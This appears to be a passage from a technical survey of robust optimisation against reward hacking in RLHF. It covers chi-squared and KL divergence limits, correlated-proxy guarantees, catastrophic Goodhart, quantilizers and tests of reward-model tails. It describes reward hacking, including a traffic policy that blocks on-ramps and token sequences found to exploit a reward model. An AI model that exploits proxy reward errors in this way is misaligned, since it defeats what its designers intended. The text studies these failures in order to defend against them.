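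They also describe when the robust rule does worse than ERM. For smooth problems with a single best θ, when n is large, its estimate has the same spread as ERM's but is centred away from the best θ by an amount proportional to √(ρ/n). This adds a term proportional to ρ/n to the expected risk. The term is large when the standard deviation of the loss changes steeply around the best θ, because the penalty then pulls the estimate towards values of θ whose losses vary less. It disappears in ordinary linear regression with normal errors and a correct model, where moving slightly away from the best θ leaves the standard deviation unchanged to first order.

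### Experiments with rare classes

Duchi and Namkoong compared the robust rule with ERM in three experiments. The first was a simulation with 50 parameters in which the data were pure noise and the best θ had a loss of zero on every point. They repeated it 1,200 times for each sample size and noise level. At a medium noise level with 100 data points, ERM had a mean risk of 0.042 and the robust rule 0.0076. With 10,000 points, ERM's mean risk was 0.0004 and the robust rule's was practically zero. As they acknowledge, the setting favours their method, since the best θ also has the least variance.

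The second experiment used real HIV data to predict, from 50,960 features, whether the virus's protease enzyme would cut a protein at a given place. Only 1,360 of the 6,590 examples were positive. Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers with the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. They trained on 90% of the data and tested on the rest, averaging the results over 50 random splits.

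| ρ | Limit on χ² | Test error | Error on the rare class | Error on the common class | Test logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% | 0.194 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

Almost all of the gain is on the rare class. ERM fits the common examples better by fitting the rare ones worse, so the rare ones have high losses and contribute much of the variance, and the worst-case distribution gives them extra weight. The test set had only 659 examples, and results differed noticeably between splits. The logistic loss, which the method was supposed to control, rose by more than three quarters. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why errors fell as this loss rose.

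The third experiment classified 804,414 Reuters news articles into four overlapping categories, with a tenth of the articles for training and the rest for testing. Economics was the rarest category, with 15% of the articles. ERM found 67.6% of the economics articles, and the robust rule with ρ = 100,000 found 76.8%. The share of economics labels that were correct fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. At ρ = 1,000,000, that share dropped to 74.8%, a sign that the method had become too cautious.

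These values of ρ are much larger than those the theory is meant for. In the HIV experiment, a limit of 3.4 lets the adversary put all the weight on any 23% of the training data, and the theorem's error term, 2Mρ/n, is more than three times the range of the losses. At that setting, the method trains the classifier on the cases with the highest losses instead of correcting for chance variation in the sample. This is useful when rare cases matter, but it needs a different justification.

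### Computing the worst case on large datasets

Finding the worst-case weights normally requires computing the loss on every data point at every training step, which is too slow for large datasets. Training on a small random batch is faster, but the worst case within a batch is on average milder than the worst case over all the data. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this bias matters. The paper studied both a fixed limit on χ² and a penalty of λ times χ² subtracted from the adversary's objective.

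The penalty is easier to handle than the fixed limit. With batches of size b, its bias shrinks like 1/b, whereas Levy and colleagues could guarantee only about 1/√b for the fixed limit. They show that neither rate can be improved in general. With the penalty, the number of gradient evaluations needed for accuracy ε grows like 1/(λε²), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. With the fixed limit, their method needs about 1/ε³, and they leave open whether 1/ε² is achievable. None of these rates depends on the size of the dataset or the model, provided the loss is convex.

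They tested the methods by training linear classifiers on features from neural networks. One dataset mixed 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones, and the other was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To get within 2% of the best objective value, training with batches of 50 to 5,000 took 9 to 16 times less computation than the full-data method on the digits and 27 to 36 times less on ImageNet. With the chi-squared penalty on ImageNet, training took 16.5 minutes instead of 380. Even batches of 10 usually introduced little bias, so the worst-case theory was pessimistic.

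Compared with ERM, the method reduced the digit classifier's loss on its worst-performing group by 17.5% to 27%, while average performance barely worsened. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by about 4 points, but lowered average accuracy by about 1 point and raised average loss by up to 10%. The rare typed digits formed a distinct group, and Levy and colleagues suspect that the method helps most with such groups.

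### When the worst case does not change the choice

Levy and colleagues also found that the benefits appeared mainly in continuous measures such as the logarithmic loss, and less in the plain error rate. There is a simple reason to expect this. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, a classifier with error rate p has variance p(1 − p). Its worst-case error rate under χ² ≤ δ is

p + √(δ · p(1 − p)) for p ≤ 1/(1 + δ), and 1 for larger p

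The worst-case error rate never decreases as the ordinary error rate p increases, so the classifier with the lowest p also has the lowest worst-case error rate. The same holds for every divergence of the form E_ref[φ(w)] with φ convex, because the worst case depends on the classifier only through p. Minimising the worst-case error rate therefore gives no reason to prefer a different classifier, however large the ball.

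Levy and colleagues list *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) among works that call for additional constraints on the ambiguity set. Such constraints can change the ranking of classifiers. If the adversary may reweight whole groups but not individual examples, the worst case depends on which groups a classifier's mistakes fall in as well as on how many it makes.

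The HIV and Reuters classifiers did change because Duchi and Namkoong trained them on the logistic loss, which can vary widely between classifiers with the same error rate. The ranking of the two policies depended on the graded rewards. If the developer had scored each evaluation as pass or fail, with pass rates of 62% for A and 64% for B, the standard deviations would have been nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.48. B would then have won, with a robust score of 0.581 to A's 0.561.

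### Sampling error and systematic error

A ball around a sample contains only reweightings of existing results, with every recorded score taken as correct. It therefore covers sampling error but not a proxy that makes the same error on every sample. Suppose policy A writes long answers, which the proxy always overrates by 0.15. The policy's true mean is then 0.47, but a constant error does not affect the standard deviation, so the robust score is still 0.608. With 40,000 evaluations the score would rise to 0.619, and the developer would be more confident in a figure that is still 0.15 too high.

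The penalty can make the choice worse. If the proxy rates B correctly, B is better than A by 0.17, but the robust rule picks A because A's scores vary less. A policy that exploits the same flaw in every answer will often have scores that vary very little.

Reweighting a sample can also miss rare flaws. A kind of response that appears once in 1,000 answers is missing from a sample of 400 about two thirds of the time, and reweighting cannot add it. If it does appear and the proxy overrates it, an adversary that favours low rewards gives it less weight because its proxy reward is high.

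The ball is also small compared with the shifts from optimisation. In the two-policy example, its limit on χ² was 2ρ/n = 0.015, whereas best-of-16 has a χ² of 7.26, almost 500 times as much. More evaluations shrink the ball but do not change how far optimisation moves a policy. The selection bound on the damage from a systematically wrong proxy depends on the spread of the reward error itself, which evaluations scored by the same proxy cannot measure, however many there are.

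## The worst true reward consistent with a correlated proxy

A guarantee about the true reward therefore needs an assumption that links that reward to the proxy. The ambiguity set consists of every true reward that satisfies the assumption, and the designer judges a policy by the one under which it performs worst. Laidlaw and colleagues propose assuming that the proxy and the true reward are correlated.

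### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

The definition of reward hacking is meant to exclude functions nobody would choose as a proxy. Optimising the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but this isn't reward hacking, because the negative was never a good measure of the true reward. The definition also needs a threshold, because a policy can fall short of the optimum without reward hacking.

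The reference policy supplies both. Write Z̃ for the proxy reward and Z for the true reward after standardising each to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. An r-correlated proxy is one for which

E_ref[Z̃ · Z] = r, with r > 0

where the average runs over the reference policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In that case the designer would have done better to keep the reference policy.

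Hacking in this sense starts later than over-optimisation. In the earlier four-response example, where the two rewards have a correlation of 0.135, the true reward starts to fall once λ is below 0.75 but does not drop below its starting value until λ is below 0.5.

Some earlier work on robust reinforcement learning assumed that the proxy is never wrong by more than a constant c. The mean error could then rise by at most 2c, however far the policy moved. Laidlaw and colleagues reject this assumption because realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. In their traffic simulator, a policy trained to maximise average speed made the autonomous cars block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely, while the cars stuck behind them faced commutes of unlimited length. They also reject an earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy, which only multiples of the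 true reward satisfy.

A proxy can be correlated with the true reward and still have large errors on state-action pairs that the reference policy rarely visits. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so average speed can be a very poor proxy when ramps are blocked and still satisfy the definition. If a state-action pair has probability p under the reference policy, its reward can lie up to √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the mean, which is about 100 for a pair with a probability of 1 in 10,000. There is no limit for pairs that the reference policy never visits. The guarantees below therefore apply only to policies that visit no such pairs.

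### Theorem 5.1

Let a be the gain in mean proxy reward over the reference policy, in reference standard deviations, and let b be the gain in true reward in the same units. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues is

b ≥ (a − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The proof applies the selection bound to the quantity Z̃ − rZ. Under the reference policy, this has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². Under the optimised policy its mean is a − rb, so

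a − rb ≤ √χ² · √(1 − r²)

and rearranging gives the theorem. The quantity Z̃ − rZ is the reward error when one measures the true reward in units that give it a standard deviation of r. Of all possible units, these make the variance of the error smallest.

A designer can maximise the right-hand side without observing the true reward. In the proxy's own units, this means maximising the mean proxy reward minus σ_proxy·√(1 − r²)·√χ², where σ_proxy is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The reference policy has a = 0 and χ² = 0, so its bound is 0. The policy with the highest bound therefore has a bound of at least 0 and, if r is right, cannot be hacking. If the reference policy is within ε standard deviations of the best possible true reward, a policy with a bound of B is within ε − B standard deviations of it.

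### The exact worst case

Theorem 5.1 holds for every true reward with correlation r, but its bound is usually lower than the true gain can go. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case. They fix the policy and let an adversary choose any true reward with correlation r and a given mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. The mean and standard deviation only shift and rescale the result, so they do not affect which policy is best.

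One can find the worst case by splitting the true reward into a part along the proxy and an uncorrelated remainder:

Z = r·Z̃ + √(1 − r²)·U

Here U has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with Z̃, and it is all that the adversary can choose. The density ratio splits in the same way:

w − 1 = a·Z̃ + v

The coefficient is a because the covariance of w with the standardised proxy is the proxy gain. The remainder v has no correlation with the proxy, so the variances add up to χ² = a² + Var(v), and Var(v) = χ² − a². The true gain is the covariance of w with Z, which is

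b = r·a + √(1 − r²)·E_ref[v·U] ≥ r·a − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − a²)

by Cauchy–Schwarz. The adversary attains the bound by setting U = −v/√(χ² − a²), which satisfies all the requirements on U. Unlike the adversary in the selection bound, this one chooses rewards, which can be negative, so the bound is exact for every policy. If χ² = a², then v is zero and the true gain is r·a whatever U is.

Liu and colleagues obtain the same formula with Lagrange multipliers for the adversary's three constraints. Fixing the standard deviation makes the set of rewards non-convex, so the solution could be only a local minimum. They rule this out with a split like the one above. The part of the reward that the adversary controls lies on a sphere, and a linear function on a sphere is stationary only at its maximum and minimum.

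The formula penalises only v, the part of the shift in probability that a linear function of the proxy reward does not explain, so shifting probability in proportion to the proxy incurs no penalty. The worst-case true reward is low wherever the policy goes more often than that linear function predicts. Liu and colleagues concede that this reward may be implausible and the resulting policy too cautious. They therefore also study a version in which the adversary can only reweight known features, such as commute time and acceleration in the traffic simulator.

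### Comparing the two bounds

Subtracting the bound of Theorem 5.1 from the exact worst case leaves

(√(1 − r²)/r) · [ √χ² − (a·√(1 − r²) + r·√(χ² − a²)) ]

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the inner bracket is at most √χ², because (1 − r²) + r² = 1 and a² + (χ² − a²) = χ². The difference is therefore never negative, so Theorem 5.1 never gives the higher value. The two values are equal only when a is positive and a² = (1 − r²)χ², where both are zero. Both are positive above that gain and negative below it, so they certify the same policies as not hacking. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, they compare as follows.

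| Proxy gain a | Exact worst case | Theorem 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.458 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.120 | −0.125 |
| 0 | −0.600 | −0.750 |

Theorem 5.1 is looser because it measures the true reward in the same units for every policy. The selection bound also applies to Z̃ − sZ for any positive s, and choosing the best s for each policy gives the exact worst case. At a = 0.9, the best value is s = 0.49 rather than 0.8.

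We can compare the bounds with the actual change in true reward in the four-response example, where r = 0.135. All gains are in reference standard deviations.

| λ | χ² | Proxy gain a | Actual true gain | Exact worst case | Theorem 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.745 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.894 | 0 | −0.060 | −0.075 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.118 | −0.302 | −0.345 | −0.708 |
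| 0.125 | 3.00 | 1.342 | −0.905 | −0.905 | −2.778 |

At λ = 0.75, w is an affine function of the proxy, so the true gain must be r·a. At λ = 0.125, the policy returns only the overrated response, and the actual true reward is exactly the one the adversary would choose. In this example, both bounds stay positive down to λ = 0.57, so they certify a true gain until shortly before hacking starts, below λ = 0.5.

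### What a weak correlation certifies

Let ρ = a/√χ², which is the correlation between w and the proxy reward under the reference policy. The condition for a positive bound then becomes

ρ² + r² > 1, with ρ > 0

ρ must exceed 0.44 if r = 0.9, 0.87 if r = 0.5, and 0.995 if r = 0.1. A linear function of the proxy explains a fraction r² of the true reward's variance. At r = 0.1 this is 1%, and the adversary can arrange the other 99% against the policy.

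Even the policies that pass have little guaranteed to them. The exact worst case is at most r·√χ², and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the bound of Theorem 5.1 is at most

((1 − √(1 − r²))/r) · √χ²

which is close to half of r·√χ² when r is small. They prove this because the 1/r in front of the theorem makes it look as if a worse proxy gave a larger guarantee. Their text describes the bound as decreasing in r, but the limit they derive increases with r. So does the bound itself when a and χ² stay fixed, because a can never exceed √χ².

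A weak correlation is enough only if w is nearly linear in the proxy reward. A chi-squared penalty produces such a w if it is strong enough to keep every response's probability above zero, which is why every such penalty improved the true reward in the earlier derivation. Best-of-N does not produce such a w. The table below assumes that the proxy rewards for a single prompt are normally distributed. Its fourth column gives the lowest correlation at which the bounds are not negative, and the last two columns assume r = 0.8.

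| N | χ² | Proxy gain a | Correlation needed | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 49.25 | 2.51 | 0.93 | −1.93 | 2.01 |

With N = 100 and a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee allows the true reward to fall by almost two standard deviations, whereas the true reward rises by two if it and the proxy are jointly normal. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the proxy's scores. A negative bound means that some true reward with the assumed correlation would fall below the reference policy's level, but it is not evidence that the actual true reward has fallen.

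Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which both rewards can improve but no policy has a positive bound. In their task for r = 0.5, one prompt appears two thirds of the time. It has a good response, with true and proxy rewards of 1, and a bad response, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0. The reference policy picks each half of the time. The other prompt has only one response, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1. Always giving the good response to the first prompt raises the mean true reward from 0 to 2/3, the highest possible value, and also raises the mean proxy reward. Yet the exact worst case for this policy is a fall in true reward of 0.41 standard deviations, because ρ is only 0.5.

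Much of the proxy's variance in this task comes from its low score on the second prompt, which no policy can change. Subtracting each prompt's average reward removes that part without affecting any policy's gain. The correlation is then 1, and the guarantee equals the actual gain. Designers working with language models should therefore compute the correlation within prompts. This subtraction does not carry over directly to tasks with many steps, where the policy's actions affect which states it reaches.

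For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a task in which the bound can be positive and the policy that maximises the bound has the highest possible true reward. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on the task as well as on r, and they conclude that it has to be determined by experiment.

### Penalties as adversaries

The exact worst case turned an adversary into a penalty on the policy. One can also start from a penalty and find the adversary that it implies. For the ordinary chi-squared penalty,

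λχ² = max over Δ of { E_π[Δ] − Var_ref(Δ)/(4λ) }

where Δ can be any change to the rewards whose mean under the reference policy is zero. The maximum is at Δ = 2λ(w − 1). Maximising the proxy reward minus λχ² is therefore the same as playing a game against an adversary who lowers the reward of each response y by Δ(y), where a negative Δ(y) raises it, and pays a cost for the spread of the changes. The adversary takes most from the responses whose probability the policy has increased most.

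Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work this out for a family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared. They also replace the adversary's cost with a hard limit on the changes. For the chi-squared penalty, any change is within the limit if

E_ref[Δ] + Var_ref(Δ)/(4λ) ≤ 0

so the adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others enough to increase the average under the reference policy. Against every change within the limit, the policy earns at least its proxy reward minus the penalty.

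In the four-response example at λ = 0.25, the policy has w = (0, 0, 1, 3), a mean proxy reward of 2.75 and a penalty of 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. The worst permitted change turns the proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0.875, 1.875, 2.375 and 2.375. The policy uses only the last two responses, which now both have a reward of 2.375, the mean proxy reward minus the penalty. Shifting probability between them would therefore not change the policy's mean reward. Brekelmans and colleagues show that, in general, the actions an optimal policy uses have equal rewards after the worst permitted change.

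They also computed the adversary's changes to the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping in water. The penalty was the KL divergence from a policy that moves at random. Next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for moving towards the water. With a weak penalty, these changes were small, and the agent went almost straight to the goal.

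*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain and colleagues, 2021) establishes a version of this equivalence for any convex penalty. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in the other direction. They start with a set of possible rewards and show that planning for the worst of them is equivalent to subtracting a penalty equal to the largest average reduction the set permits for the given policy. Statisticians have long known such results, but a later version of the paper, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), lists only four works that had made the connection in reinforcement learning.

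The shape of the set determines whether the penalty has any effect. If the proxy can be wrong by up to c in every state, the worst case lowers every policy's average reward by c, so the robust choice is still the policy with the highest proxy reward. A limit on correlation ties the errors in different states together. Liu and colleagues point out that this keeps the adversary from making every state as bad as possible at once. It also puts their problem outside the standard equivalence results, which assume the adversary can treat each state separately, so they had to solve it directly.

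### The square root and the plain penalty

Theorem 5.1 leads to a penalty on √χ², whereas many methods penalise χ² itself. The quantity √χ²·σ is the most an adversary can lower a policy's expected reward by changing the reward, if the changes have mean zero and standard deviation at most σ. The limit σ is the same for every policy. Under the penalty λχ², the worst change has standard deviation 2λ√χ², so the adversary becomes stronger as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

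The difference matters most for small moves. Suppose a policy moves a fraction ε of the way from the reference policy to a new one. The proxy gain and √χ² then shrink in proportion to ε, but χ² in proportion to ε². With the plain penalty, a small enough move towards a higher proxy reward is therefore always worthwhile, however large λ is. With the square root, shrinking a move does not change whether it is worthwhile. If ρ is at most √(1 − r²) for every available policy, none has a higher objective than the reference policy.

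In the two-prompt task with r = 0.5, the square-root penalty therefore leaves the reference policy unchanged, while the plain penalty shifts probability towards the good response. That shift raises the true reward in this task, but it would lower some other true reward with the same correlation with the proxy. The square-root penalty protects against that possibility but gives up the improvement.

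When the square-root penalty does move the policy, the plain penalty could have produced the same policy. If the coefficient of √χ² is k, the matching plain coefficient is λ = k/(2√χ²), with χ² evaluated at the final policy. The correlation r determines k directly, as σ_proxy·√(1 − r²), but λ also depends on how far the policy moves.

In the four-response example, the correct value of r gives a k that matches λ = 0.74, where the mean true reward is 0.831, just short of its peak of 0.833. Liu and colleagues' exact worst case is highest at λ = 0.75, where the mean true reward peaks. A designer who believed that r was 0.9 and used the square-root penalty would get a true reward of about 0.25, well below the reference policy's 0.75.

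## Why KL divergence is not enough

Most RLHF systems limit the KL divergence instead of χ². The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL penalty as the most popular regulariser as of 2026, and adds that alternatives have tended to appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, so it increases only slightly when a very rare response becomes much more likely, which is harmless only if the reward model's errors on very rare responses are not very large.

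### A rare exploit

Suppose the reference policy produces a certain response with probability 10⁻¹⁸, the proxy overrates it by 1,000,000, and no other response has any error. Optimisation raises its probability to 10⁻³, so the mean error rises by 1,000. The density ratio is 10¹⁵, and the two divergences are

KL ≈ 10⁻³ × log(10¹⁵) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.034

χ² ≈ (10⁻³)² / 10⁻¹⁸ = 10¹²

KL divergence was 0.30 in the earlier two-outcome example, about nine times its value in this one. The selection bound is exact here, with σ = 10⁻³ and √χ² = 10⁶ giving a gain of 10³.

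A comparison is fair only if the limits are similarly strict. Each limit in the table is therefore the smallest that allows a policy to drop half of its responses and double the probability of the rest. Such a policy has w = 2 on the responses it keeps, χ² = 1 and KL = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

| Limit | Highest probability of the exploit | Rise in mean error |
|---|---|---|
| KL ≤ 0.69 | 0.019 | 19,000 |
| χ² ≤ 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 |
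| w ≤ 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹² |

If the exploit were a million times rarer, the KL limit would still allow a probability of 0.014, while the chi-squared limit would allow only 10⁻¹². For an exploit with reference probability q, a KL limit of K allows a probability of at most (K + log 2)/log(1/q), which falls very slowly as q shrinks. A chi-squared limit of δ allows about √(δq). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training on automatic checks of a model's answers, similarly states that a KL limit implies a small probability of hacking only if both the limit and the reference policy's probability of hacking are small.

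### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no KL limit, however strict, helps when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. They show in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any ε above zero, some reweighting of the distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

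The proof picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of errors above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, because a probability of c/t now falls on errors larger than t. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P_ref(e > t))

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases. The rare exploit is one step of this construction, with c = 1,000 and reference probabilities that fall like t⁻³.

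| Error t | Reference probability | Optimised probability | Rise in mean error | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 0.034 | 10¹² |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻³⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 0.00000006 | 10¹⁸ |

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which generate a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. Neither theorem assumes anything about how the error relates to the true reward.

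A KL penalty can fail when the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed. Some policies then achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Their true reward is essentially no higher than the reference policy's, because such a small divergence can barely change the expected value of a light-tailed quantity. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

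The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that under a fixed KL penalty, the reward and the divergence will more likely grow together, which may also raise the true reward. They are more worried about systems that hold the KL divergence near a target, as some RLHF implementations do, because a policy can make its rare hacks more extreme without increasing the divergence. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy also loses less of it by giving up ordinary quality than by hacking less often.

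### When KL is enough

KL has a selection bound of its own. For any t > 0,

t·E_π[e] − KL = E_π[log(exp(t·e)/w)] ≤ log E_π[exp(t·e)/w] ≤ log E_ref[exp(t·e)]

The first inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, and the second because dividing by w turns a mean under the optimised policy into one under the reference policy. Rearranging gives

E_π[e] ≤ (KL + log E_ref[exp(t·e)]) / t

This is finite if exp(t·e) has a finite mean under the reference policy for at least one t > 0, which is true of light-tailed errors. Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues shows that a limit on KL then limits the mean error, and that the change in the mean goes to zero as KL does.

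For normally distributed errors, the best choice of t limits the rise in the mean error to σ·√(2·KL). The same limit holds, with a suitable σ, for errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives this limit for the proxy reward and uses it to explain why reward grows like √KL in experiments. No training algorithm can exceed the limit, since it depends only on the tails of the reward under the reference policy.

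Mroueh also shows that the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, under weaker assumptions than earlier proofs needed. The table applies both selection bounds to best-of-N with normally distributed errors and lists the results in standard deviations. The last column assumes that the proxy ranks responses by their errors.

| N | KL | KL bound | Chi-squared bound | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
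| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 2.69 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 7.02 | 2.51 |

So when the errors are known to be normal, KL gives much the better bound at large N.

Limiting the error does not by itself improve the true reward. Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues adds the assumption that the error and the true reward are independent. If both are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the mean true reward then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The reason is visible in the density ratio, which is proportional to

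exp(proxy reward/λ) = exp(true reward/λ) × exp(error/λ)

If the two factors are independent and have finite means under the reference policy, the second does not affect the distribution of the true reward, which is the same as if the proxy had no error.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that it is not enough to assume instead, apparently more mildly, that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy rewards then most likely come from middling responses with large errors. As selection favours ever higher proxy rewards, the mean true reward approaches a finite limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but direct calculation gives 1.

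They suggest that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, since responses with large errors may also have features that people dislike. They don't rule out that the reward models in those experiments had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

### The tails of open reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models that did reasonably well on a standard benchmark, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's on the Llama responses looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random text had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but were consistent with light tails.

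Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Their example scored 2.24, but Llama's log-probability of producing it was about −1,340. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. Even the KL divergence is large for an exploit this rare, at 13.35, and the χ² divergence would be about 10⁵⁷⁸.

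These results suggest that the two models did not have the kind of exploit that defeats a KL limit, but the evidence is indirect because the tests measured the proxy reward rather than its error. The conclusion about errors depends on the reasonable assumption that a heavy-tailed error would usually make the proxy heavy-tailed too. A sample of 16,000 also gives little information about responses much rarer than one in 16,000. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

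A reward model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so strictly speaking its errors are bounded and light-tailed. The KL bound is then finite but can be too loose to be useful. For errors between 0 and 1,000,000, a KL divergence of 0.034 guarantees only that the mean error rises by no more than about 130,000. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat errors as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.

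Designers can also prevent catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the proxy reward, for instance by clipping it, but this can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true reward is heavy-tailed because financial returns are. Clipped rewards would give the agent no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

### What each limit requires of the errors

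The three limits in the first table can be ranked by strictness. If w is at most c everywhere, then χ² is at most c − 1. If χ² is limited, so is KL, because KL ≤ log(1 + χ²). Neither implication holds in reverse. A stricter limit on w needs weaker assumptions about the errors.

| Limit on | What must be finite under the reference policy | Power-law tails P_ref(e > t) ≈ t⁻ᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| KL | The mean of exp(t·e) for some t > 0 | Never enough |
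| χ² | The variance of e | Enough if k > 2 |
| The largest w | The mean of e | Enough if k > 1 |

A single rare error of size B and reference probability q illustrates this order. Up to constants, it can raise the mean error by B/log(1/q) under a KL limit, B·√q under a chi-squared limit, and B·q under a cap on w. For the increase to stay bounded as B grows, q must fall exponentially in B under the KL limit, like 1/B² under the chi-squared limit, and only like 1/B under the cap.

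Other divergences have intermediate moment requirements. If the limit is on the mean of w^α under the reference policy, with α above 1, the bound from Hölder's inequality (a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz) requires a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). This order is 2 for chi-squared, where α = 2, and 1.5 for α = 3. As α grows, it approaches 1, the order required when w is capped.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume a given correlation between the proxy and the true reward. This fixes the variance of the error but none of its exponential moments, so their guarantee for the true reward needs a limit on χ² divergence and would fail under a limit on KL divergence.

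Statisticians make the same exchange in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how far the average loss of a randomised predictor can exceed its average on a sample of n points. These bounds normally contain a KL divergence. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives a version with the chi-squared divergence instead, which assumes only that the losses have variance at most κ. With probability 1 − ε, the excess is at most √(κ(1 + χ²)/(nε)). Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99.9% makes this bound ten times larger.

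Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which caps w directly. It ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, so w is 1/q for those actions and 0 for the rest. If the hidden costs of actions are never negative, their mean is at most 1/q times its level under the reference policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a quantilizer that picks from the top 10%, whose mean cost is at most 10 times that of the reference policy. For one that picks from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with such a guarantee.

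The guarantee limits hidden harm only relative to the reference policy. If that policy already does serious hidden harm, multiplying it by 100 may be unacceptable. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Caps multiply over successive choices, so a policy that picks from the top 10% ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times more likely.

A finite bound on the error does not guarantee that the true reward improves either. Kwa and colleagues study selecting outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the mean true reward returns to its reference level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead falls faster than every exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the mean true reward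 grows without limit.

When the errors have infinite variance, the chi-squared bound is infinite, and no better bound exists. If the errors are never negative and have a finite mean, replacing every error above t by t gives truncated errors with a finite standard deviation σ_t, which grows without limit as t increases. For large t, a policy can have weights w that are linear in the truncated error and never negative, and this policy attains the selection bound. It raises the mean truncated error by √δ·σ_t, so the mean of the original errors also becomes arbitrarily large as t increases. This happens for every positive δ, so a version of catastrophic Goodhart also occurs with χ².

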